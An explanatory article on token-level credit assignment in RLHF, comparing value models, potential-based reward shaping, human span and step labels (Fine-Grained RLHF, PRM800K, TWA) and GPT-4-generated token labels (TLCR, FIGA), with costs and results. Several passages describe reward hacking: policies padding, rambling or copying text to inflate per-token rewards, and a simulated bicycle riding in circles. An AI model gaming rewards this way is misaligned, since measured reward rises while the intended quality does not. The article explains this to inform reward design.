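# Token-level rewards in preference learning: the cost of separate reward models and labelled data, and the alternatives

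## Why a preference label does not say which tokens earned it

Preference learning trains a language model on human judgements of its output. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. Developers apply preference learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns from rewards on its own responses. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems developed with it.

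A preference label applies to a whole response, which often contains hundreds of tokens, and one or two of them may be the entire reason people disliked it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token contributed. Solving it has usually required either more detailed labels or an additional model, both of which are expensive.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes the prompt and the response so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next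 token, and the episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The language model being trained is the policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$.

Language is an unusually simple case of this formalism. Choosing a token always appends that token to the text, so the transitions are deterministic, as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Only one sequence of choices can therefore lead to any given partial response.

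In an invented example, someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "The capital is Sydney." Ignoring the end marker, the answer has five tokens: *The*, *capital*, *is*, *Sydney* and the full stop. A separate scoring model gives the answer −2. On another attempt, the language model answers "The capital is Canberra." and the scoring model gives it 1.

### From comparisons to a score

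Such scores start with people ranking responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following models, for which about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The ranking dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even labels for whole responses are noisy.

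A reward model turns these labels into numbers. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$, and developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which ties the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ to the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is $-\log P$, averaged over the pairs. If Canberra scores 1 and Sydney scores −2, the difference is 3, so the predicted probability that a person prefers Canberra is about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. If both answers had the same score, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69, and training would push the scores apart.

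The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by its contractors averaged 0. The loss has no terms for individual tokens, so training produces a response-level reward, one number for the whole text.

### One score on the last token

The usual algorithm for the next stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes tokens that led to better results than expected more probable and the others less so. PPO needs a reward at every step, and the reward model supplies one number per response. The standard fix, which Wu and colleagues write out, is to put that number on the last token:

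$$r_T = R(x,y), \qquad r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T$$

In the example, the full stop receives −2 and the other four tokens receive nothing. Most implementations also subtract a small penalty at every token where the policy drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. This penalty varies from token to token but contains no information about which tokens people liked. Chan and colleagues describe it only as a regulariser.

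PPO assigns each token all the reward that comes after it, so the penalty does not fall on the full stop alone. Without discounting (shrinking rewards that arrive later), the reward after *The* is −2, the same as after *Sydney*. On its own, this sample therefore penalises *The*, *capital* and *is* as much as the wrong city. The error averages out over many samples, because "The capital is" also precedes *Canberra*, where the reward is 1, but this happens slowly. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that noise in the training signal grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions.

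PPO's remedy is a value model, $V(s)$, which predicts from a partial response the reward still to come. Suppose the policy answers Canberra two times in three and Sydney otherwise. An accurate value model then outputs 0 for "The capital is" (two thirds of 1 plus one third of −2), and −2 once *Sydney* is there. At each token PPO can compute how far the outlook changed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

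For the five tokens this gives 0, 0, 0, −2, 0. The penalty arrived at the full stop, and the value model moved it to *Sydney*, the token that caused it. A useless value model that outputs 0 for every partial response gives 0, 0, 0, 0, −2 instead, which leaves the penalty on the full stop.

The credit each token receives therefore depends on how accurate the value model is. Schulman and colleagues introduced a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much the algorithm relies on that model. At $\lambda = 0$ the algorithm uses $\delta_t$ alone, which has little noise but is systematically wrong wherever $V$ is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual outcome minus $V(s_t)$, which is right on average whatever $V$ outputs, but noisy. In the example, it assigns −2 to each of the first four tokens even when $V$ is perfect. Schulman and colleagues regard the systematic error as worse than the noise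 because collecting more samples does not remove it.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, says the quality of value models on text is debated. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses no value model. It samples several responses to each prompt, compares each response's score with those of the group, and gives every token in a response the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works when responses are fairly short.

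### Three splits that fit the same label

Suppose we skipped the value model and gave PPO a separate reward for each token. Here are three ways to divide a reward of −2 among the tokens.

| Split | The | capital | is | Sydney | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Even | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −2 |
| All on the wrong city | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

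Anyone who knows the capital of Australia will choose the bottom row, but because of that knowledge, not the label. If a response's score is the sum of its token rewards, the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the two sums, so all three rows give the Canberra answer a 0.95 probability of being preferred and incur the same loss. So would a split that rewarded the wrong city, with −5 on *The* and 3 on *Sydney*, provided the token rewards in the Canberra answer still added up to 1.

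Because the two responses differ in a single word, comparing them helps a little. If the reward for a token depends only on the text up to and including that token, then *The*, *capital* and *is* earn the same in both responses and cancel, so the difference of 3 has to come from the city or the full stop after it. We can't tell which from the comparison. This pair is also about as favourable as any, since two sampled responses to an ordinary prompt often diverge within a few words, after which no rewards cancel.

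### Equal totals leave the best policy unchanged

It might seem, then, that training on the wrong split would teach the policy the wrong thing. In one important sense it does not. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two splits that give every response $y$ the same total, $R(x,y)$. Without discounting, the quantity that training tries to maximise on prompt $x$ is the expected total:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \sum_t r_t(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = J_{r'}(\pi)$$

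The two objectives are equal for every policy, so they rank all policies in the same order. The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't change this ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from both objectives for any given policy. The ranking also stays the same if the totals differ by an amount that is the same for every response to the prompt.

With discounting, the total reward would depend on which token receives the −2. At a discount factor of 0.9 per token, −2 on the full stop counts as −1.31 from the start of the response, while −2 on *Sydney* counts as −1.46. Work on language models usually sets the factor to 1, so the total is the same in both cases.

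A good split can make learning faster or steadier. Chan and colleagues report both effects when they spread a reward model's score over the tokens, and they add that training may settle on a better policy in practical cases. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the best possible policy, because real training stops short of that policy and a clearer signal can change where it stops. However, no split can correct a wrong total. If the reward model had mistakenly given the Sydney answer 1, every division of that 1 would teach the policy to answer Sydney.

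A scheme that changes the totals, by contrast, changes the goal. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 for each fluent token. The Canberra answer rises from 1 to 1.5. A rambling 40-token answer that still names Sydney and gets −2 from the reward model rises to 2. The highest-scoring policy now rambles and gets the capital wrong. This is reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same effect in other reinforcement-learning tasks, where bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their ending, and even a bonus given once can change which episodes score highest.

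In a classic case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### Potential-based shaping

The standard way to add intermediate rewards without this risk comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, which they call a potential, and add to each step's reward

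$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the state after the action. With $\gamma = 1$ the added rewards telescope. Over a whole response they sum to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start, and everything in between cancels.

For tasks that end, $\Phi$ has to be zero at every final state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. The bonus of 0.1 per token is a difference of potentials, with $\Phi$ equal to 0.1 times the number of tokens so far, but this $\Phi$ is not zero when the response ends. Setting it to zero there subtracts the whole bonus at the last token, which removes the incentive to ramble.

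In the running example, the reward is −2 on the last token and 0 on the others. Suppose $\Phi$ is 0 up to "The capital is", −2 after *Sydney* and 0 after the full stop. The shaped reward is then 0 + (−2) − 0 = −2 for *Sydney* and −2 + 0 − (−2) = 0 for the full stop, as in the bottom row of the table. PPO used the same calculation with its value model. Schulman and colleagues show that the shaped reward equals $\delta_t$ when $\Phi = V$.

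For text, any two splits with equal totals are shapings of each other. Given splits $r$ and $r'$, let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of $r' - r$ over the tokens written so far. This is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to $s$. $\Phi$ is zero at the start because nothing has been written, and zero at the end because the totals agree. The one exception is a scheme that uses the finished response to divide its score, so that the reward for *The* depends on later tokens. This scheme does not fit the definition of shaping, because $\Phi$ may use only the text so far, but the equal-totals argument still applies to it.

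*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse of the 1999 theorem for decision problems in general. When added rewards depend only on single transitions and nothing more is assumed about the task, only potential-based shaping is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant.

The theorem holds for any potential, good or bad, but the choice affects how fast learning goes. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because every state then has a remaining value of zero and there is little left to learn. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for a simpler family of algorithms, shaping has exactly the same effect as changing the learner's initial guesses about the value of each action.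 In some tasks with a goal to reach, initial guesses that are too low can make the time to find the goal exponential in the size of the problem. PPO does not belong to that family, so the result is a reason to be careful about how the reward is split, but it does not measure how much a bad split slows learning in language models.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly how much of a reward function a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons. Comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping (and up to rewards on steps that can never occur). Comparisons of fragments, which include comparing a single step with no step, determine the reward of every possible step. The proof assumes infinite data and labelers whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry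 formula exactly, so actual labels will be less informative. It also uses discounted rewards, though the telescoping works the same way without discounting. Collecting more of the usual whole-response labels will not remove this ambiguity, but labels on parts of responses could.

### What the missing information costs

One of the two usual remedies is to have people, or a stronger language model, mark the phrases or steps that are wrong. The other is to train an additional model, called a credit-assignment model, to divide credit among tokens. An ordinary reward model is not a dependable substitute because it learns only from finished responses, and its training loss does not directly constrain the scores it gives midway through a response. Chan and colleagues criticize both remedies because feedback on intermediate steps requires much more detailed human work, and almost all earlier methods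 for redistributing reward train another predictive model.

"Expensive" here covers four requirements, and a method can need little of one but a lot of another. Two of them are labels, which take people's time or fees for a stronger model, and additional training, which means fitting any model the pipeline doesn't already have.

Memory is often the tightest limit during training. Wang and colleagues count four models that PPO in its usual form already keeps loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one more 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, and a model that is still being trained needs several times that. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and needs only the policy and the reference model.

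Computation per response is the easiest requirement to overlook. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to produce less toxic text, they rewarded each sentence without new labels or a new reward model. They ran an existing toxicity detector after each sentence and used the change in its score as the reward. A ten-sentence response therefore takes ten queries instead of the one needed for a single score. Similarly, GRPO frees memory by dropping the value model but has to generate a group of responses to every prompt.

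## Human labels on spans and steps, and what they cost

The most direct way to find out which part of a response people disliked is to ask them. Annotators can highlight the wrong phrase in an answer or judge a worked solution line by line, and developers can turn those marks into rewards given partway through the response. For long answers, the evidence is mixed on whether such labels deserve their reputation for costing much more than a choice between two responses. The cost depends on who does the labelling and how often they have to repeat it.

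### Turning marked errors into rewards

For their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check a language model's answers to factual questions against Wikipedia passages. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or that the passages didn't support. They also noted information the answers should have included.

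Each type of error has its own reward model. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model does the same for every sentence. Missing information has no location in the text, so the completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. During PPO, token $a_t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

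Here $k$ indexes the reward models, $j$ runs over the $L_k$ segments that model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so its last token gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, and the answer is complete, so its last token gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. In the same illustration, a preference-based reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

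These rewards are still coarser than tokens. "The capital is Sydney." is a single sentence, so its factuality reward goes on the full stop, the same token that received the response-level reward. The value model still has to identify the wrong word within each segment.

### What the extra detail bought

The toxicity experiment gave the larger improvement. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, either on one score per response or on the change in a toxicity detector's score after each sentence. They then took the most toxic of four responses to each test prompt. The average toxicity of these responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 11.75 with the whole-response reward and 9.77 with the sentence rewards.

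The sentence rewards add up to the whole-response reward plus a constant, so with equal drift penalties, splitting the reward would leave the best policy unchanged and could only make it easier to learn. But Wu and colleagues set the drift penalty to $\beta = 0.3$ for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards, aiming for similar fluency, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

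The question-answering experiment, unlike the toxicity one, tested new human labels. Workers examined answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text after fine-grained training than after preference training. They judged the answers from fine-grained training more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5% and equally complete in the rest. Preference training had made the answers more irrelevant or repetitive than they were before training.

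Overall quality was closer. Workers rated the fine-grained answer better on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), a margin that chance could easily produce. Still, the preference-trained policy had learned from this same kind of overall judgement, so even a draw is a respectable result for the fine labels.

Unlike the toxicity rewards, these rewards change the totals. Every sentence without a factual error earns another 0.5, so a policy can raise its score by writing more of them. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers grew about 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. The relevance model normally limits this, but only at a suitable weight. Lowering its weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the answers by almost half. Someone has to choose the weights and error types for each task.

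### Prices per question, per response and per token

Wu and colleagues report that fine-grained labelling and preference labelling each took about 6 minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, which matches their reported hourly pay of $16.50. The base rate for either task was $1.50 per question, plus a $0.30 bonus when there were three or more passages to read, so doing both tasks would have cost at least $3 per question.

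For the same $1.65, a worker marking errors covered one response, while a worker giving preferences read four responses and compared all six possible pairs. Preferences therefore cost about 28 cents per pair and took a minute and a half per response. Marking errors was four times as expensive per response, but part of that payment was for rewriting the answer without its errors, which only the completeness model needed. In both tasks, workers spent some of the six minutes reading the question and passages.

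At the average rate, labels for the 2,853 training questions cost about $4,700 whether they are fine-grained or preference-based, so a developer with a fixed budget cares more about how much a reward model can learn from them. The reward model trained on preferences predicted only 57.2% of held-out comparisons correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Among the models trained on fine-grained labels, the completeness model predicted 70.9% of its own comparisons correctly, and the relevance and factuality models classified 69.6% and 77.8% of segments correctly. These are different prediction tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but together with the human evaluation they suggest that fine-grained labels were at least as good a use of the money.

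Finding nearly every error costs far more. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to mark ten types of problem in paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens, rate the severity of each and explain it. They paid each worker $3.50 per paragraph. Because each worker missed many errors in pilot studies, they assigned ten to every paragraph, bringing the cost to $35, or 24 to 44 cents per token. The pay was generous, since the median time was 212 seconds, which would cost about 88 cents at their target minimum of $15 an hour. They were measuring text quality, whereas a developer collecting training data might accept fewer workers and more missed errors.

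Marking errors takes much less time than fixing them. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, mostly translation students, work on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, and they estimated the difference statistically at 42 seconds. That works out to roughly 10 seconds to mark a sentence and 50 to correct one.

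| Study | Task for one worker | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mark and rewrite one answer | about 6 min | $1.65 |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four answers in six pairs | about 6 min | $1.65 |
| Dou and colleagues | Mark and explain errors in one paragraph | 3.5 min (median) | $3.50 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Mark errors in one translated sentence | about 10 s | about €0.30, averaged over marking and correcting |

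### Why annotators mark spans and not tokens

People agree more readily on whether a text contains an error than on where the error starts and ends. Wu and colleagues had two workers label each of 300 answers. The workers rarely chose exactly the same span boundaries, but they agreed in 83% of cases on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues chose their segment sizes on this basis.

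Some of this agreement would happen by chance. About 48% of sub-sentences in the training data counted as containing a relevance error, so two workers guessing at that rate would agree half the time, well below the observed 83%. Workers judged 75% of answers incomplete, so chance agreement on completeness is about 62%.

Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with those of the other nine. For redundant text, 88% of what one worker marked was also marked by someone else, but that worker found only 35% of what the others had marked. For factual errors that depend on general knowledge, the figures were 22% and 3%. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a token is fine, and a token-level reward built from one person's marks would treat many errors as good text.

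Kreutzer and colleagues also found low agreement on translations. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.201 for markings and 0.542 for corrections. They computed it from the share of words marked or changed in each sentence, so it measures agreement on how much was wrong, not on which words were wrong. Their annotators also couldn't mark a missing word or bad word order, since neither belongs to a single token.

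Even a perfectly placed error span can contain tokens that are not mistakes. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, give the example of a translation that says "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "adversity". A language model may split *disguise* into the tokens *dis* and *guise*. The mistake is choosing *dis*. After that, *guise* is the most sensible continuation, and penalizing it would teach the model something false about spelling. Annotators see whole words and would not be expected to label the parts separately.

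### Training on marked errors without a reward model

Zhang and colleagues leave that division to the model being trained. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), uses translations in which professional translators had already marked the errors and their severity for an annual translation competition. For each marked span, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t\Big)$$

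where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ given the text before it. The weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives *dis* a probability of 0.3 and *guise* 0.99. Penalising each token separately by $-\log(1-p_t)$ would give a loss of 0.36 for *dis* and 4.6 for *guise*, so *guise* would get the heavier penalty even though the error lies in choosing *dis*. TWA penalises the product of the two probabilities, 0.297, which gives a loss of 0.35. The model can reduce this loss to about 0.01 by lowering the probability of *dis* to 0.01 and leaving *guise* at 0.99.

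TWA uses ordinary training to make unmarked tokens before the first error more probable. It ignores unmarked tokens after the first error, because they follow text that the improved model should no longer write.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 602-million-parameter model on about 28,000 English-to-German translations and 31,000 Chinese-to-English ones. They scored the results with MetricX, an automatic quality measure on which lower is better. For German, TWA improved the score from 4.20 to 2.94, compared with 3.57 for imitating all the same translations and 3.79 for DPO on preference pairs built from the same marks. For Chinese, TWA (4.09) and DPO (4.07) were about level. MetricX's developers had tuned it on the same marked translations, which might favour TWA, but COMET, which has no such overlap, ranked TWA first for both languages.

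Zhang and colleagues also trained a model only on human reference translations and on machine translations with no marked errors. This simpler method requires knowing only whether a translation contains an error, not where. It did nearly as well as TWA with the same references added, scoring 2.95 for German against TWA's 2.88.

Kreutzer and colleagues had found an even smaller benefit from knowing which words were marked. They fine-tuned a translation model on about 1,000 marked sentences, with a weight of 0.5 on each unmarked token and −0.5 on each marked one. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 23.9 to 24.6, the same as after training on full corrections. When they replaced the marks in each sentence with a single score based on the share of words marked, BLEU was still 24.5. Randomly placed marks gave 24.1.

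The difference between the two studies may come from the data. Zhang and colleagues had nearly thirty times as many translations per language, and professionals had graded the errors by severity. The marks Kreutzer and colleagues collected were inconsistent and may contain little usable information beyond the rough number of errors. Both studies worked mostly with sentences or short passages. Knowing where the errors are should matter more in a long response, where one score covers more text.

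### Step labels for mathematics

A worked solution is already divided into steps. The best-known set of human step labels is OpenAI's PRM800K, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used to train a process reward model, which scores each step. The dataset contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. A model based on GPT-4 generated the solutions. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

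For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The labels on a wrong solution therefore identify the first mistake and the sound steps before it, but don't cover the later steps. Lightman and colleagues argue that this keeps the cost close to that of judging the whole solution, because without an answer to check against, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it.

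Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about prose. An annotator has to find an invented fact before labelling a response as containing one, and recording its location then takes little more than a click. The argument is strong for factual and logical errors but weaker for tone or style, where a reader can prefer one response without being able to point to a specific passage as the reason.

Lightman and colleagues also saved money by choosing which solutions to label. Labelling a solution with an obvious error does little to improve the reward model, so they picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current best process reward model. That model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds.

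In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. They used their largest reward model in place of human labellers because, they explain, collecting human data was too expensive to test these choices at full scale. The gain with human labellers could therefore differ.

The published total also leaves out some of the work. Labelers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but Lightman and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the labels because they served as quality checks or the labeler could not complete the task. In an early phase that supplied about 5% of the dataset, labelers judged several alternatives for each step. They spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, so Lightman and colleagues switched to complete solutions written in advance.

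### Time, expertise and relabelling

Annotator time grows with the length of the response and the number of people who read it, and the number of readers can easily be the larger factor. Dou and colleagues used ten workers per paragraph, which made annotation cost ten times as much as it would have with one. Wu and colleagues used a single worker for most answers and accepted that some errors would be missed.

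Expert labelers cost more per minute and more to recruit. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification task and kept 15 workers. Dou and colleagues paid each candidate $40 to complete a course and test. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' own judgements on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and kept checking them afterwards. Extra workers are a poor substitute for expertise, because ten people with the same background may all miss the same false claim. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by supplying the passages, so their workers had to read carefully but did not need to know the subject.

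Each label applies to only one text, and a policy in training keeps producing new texts that need labels of their own. PPO in the question-answering experiment used 80,000 responses, which would have cost $132,000 to label by hand at $1.65 each. Wu and colleagues instead trained three reward models on labelled answers from the initial policy and kept those models fixed, so they needed both human labels and extra models. This lost some accuracy, as the relevance model was correct on about 70% of sub-sentences, while two people agreed on 83%.

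TWA needs no reward model, and its labels cost nothing extra because the competition had already paid for them. However, the labels describe other systems' translations, so any new mistakes the model starts to make during training would need new labels.

PRM800K's ten rounds of labelling did not address this problem either, because the same fixed model wrote every solution and only the reward model changed between rounds. Lightman and colleagues used the resulting reward model to pick the best of many solutions and left training the policy for later work. If the policy had also changed, labellers would have had to keep up with both models.

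PRM800K shows that manual step labelling is feasible for a company with OpenAI's resources, but few developers could afford to repeat it each time their policy changes. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) goes further, calling manual step labelling time-consuming and infeasible, and describes a shift towards automatic labels.

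## Token labels written by a stronger language model

A language model stronger than the one in training can replace the annotators who mark errors. Most methods of this kind have the stronger model correct a response with as few changes as possible, then treat the changed tokens as the ones that mattered. People take much longer to correct errors than to mark them, but a language model can rewrite a whole response for a fraction of a cent.

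Pairing a response with its minimal correction is also better for assigning credit than pairing two sampled responses, because the response and its correction share most of their text, like the Sydney and Canberra answers.

### From a revision to a reward

*TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, comes from researchers at KAIST in South Korea and three other institutions. It turns ordinary preference pairs into token rewards in four steps.

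1. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both responses. It works out why people preferred one and revises the rejected one accordingly, changing as little as possible. In the running example, it changes *Sydney* to *Canberra* and leaves the rest alone.
2. An algorithm finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the revised one (their number is called the Levenshtein distance). Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced get a negative label, tokens that it introduced get a positive label, and all others are neutral. *Sydney* is therefore negative and *Canberra* positive.
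3. A 7-billion-parameter model, the discriminator, learns to predict these labels from the prompt and the text up to and including the token. Its output $D$ is the probability that the token is positive. The training target is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one.
4. During PPO, each token receives the reward $r_t = 2D - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.1 for *Sydney* and 0.5 for the other four tokens. The rewards are then 0, 0, 0, −0.8, 0, so the penalty falls on the wrong city even without the value model. However, the discriminator is not given a preferred response at this stage, so it can penalise *Sydney* only if it has learned that Sydney is not the capital, either from the labels or before training on them.

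The loss is cross-entropy, which is lowest when $D$ equals the average target for a token in its context. If $P_+$, $P_-$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities of the three labels there, then $D = P_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0$, and

$$2D - 1 = P_+ - P_-$$

A token that GPT-4 would remove in 30% of similar cases and otherwise leave alone earns −0.3. TLCR presents these values as degrees of preference, but they measure how likely an edit is, not how much the error matters. A comma and dangerous medical advice would both earn −1 if GPT-4 always removed them.

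### What the token rewards added

The TLCR team used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, for both the policy and the discriminator. Of their 112,000 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, 20% went to supervised fine-tuning, 40% to the reward model or discriminator, and 40% to reinforcement learning. They tested the policies on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

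| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.90 |
| PPO, response-level reward learned from GPT-4's revisions | 4.21 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| PPO, response-level reward learned from the original pairs | 4.68 |
| TLCR with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR with continuous rewards | 5.04 |

The 4.21 comes from a control experiment. GPT-4's revisions contain information that the original pairs lack, so TLCR's improvement might have come from better data rather than token rewards. To test this, the team trained an ordinary reward model on pairs of a rejected response and its revision. The resulting policy did worse than ordinary PPO, so the revisions alone do not explain TLCR's score.

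Continuous rewards beat fixed ones by only 0.15 points, a small margin on 80 questions. A comparison on AlpacaEval's 805 questions is more convincing. GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with continuous rewards to those from the fixed-reward model 60.8% of the time, and to those from the ordinary PPO model 77.2% of the time.

GPT-4 both wrote the revisions and graded the answers, so the policy's gains may come partly from learning what GPT-4 rates highly. But five human annotators also favoured TLCR. They picked the best of four answers to each of 100 prompts, and TLCR received about 45% of their votes, compared with 25% expected by chance. The TLCR policy also scored 4.13 on the ordinary reward model, close to the 4.28 scored by PPO, which trained directly on that reward.

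### Token rewards and response length

In another experiment, TLCR trained one policy with only positive token rewards and another with only negative ones. Positive rewards alone made responses longer, because an extra token could raise the total reward but never lower it. Negative rewards alone made responses shorter, for the opposite reason. Both policies also drifted much further from the fine-tuned model, and their perplexity rose sharply.

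The team describes this as reward hacking. TLCR's total is the sum of the discriminator's rewards, so filler that earns even 0.05 per token raises it, as the earlier bonus for fluent tokens did. The equal-totals argument, that dividing a fixed score among tokens leaves the best policy unchanged, doesn't apply because TLCR has no fixed score. If only negative rewards count, the Canberra answer and an empty answer both earn 0.

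Using both positive and negative rewards helps only where the discriminator detects padding. In one of the team's examples, it rewards a list of the first ten prime numbers but penalises the same list when the answer repeats it. The filler rewarded at 0.05 per token would still increase the total reward, unless the penalty for drifting from the reference model outweighed it.

### Other uses of a minimal edit

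A discriminator is not essential. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, introduced FIGA, which trains the policy directly on the edits. They collected poor responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, and ChatGPT revised each one with a better reference response as a guide. The revisions needed about 39 edits on average, roughly half as many as turning the original into the reference. If $\tilde y$ is the revised response and $\hat y$ the original, the loss is

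$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{new}} \log \pi(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) + 0.5 \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{removed}} \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

FIGA's training makes *Canberra* more probable and ignores unchanged tokens. It penalises a removed token, here *Sydney*, only if the model gave it a probability above about 0.55. A model that answers *Sydney* one time in three would therefore receive no direct penalty, though making *Canberra* more probable would still leave less probability for *Sydney*.

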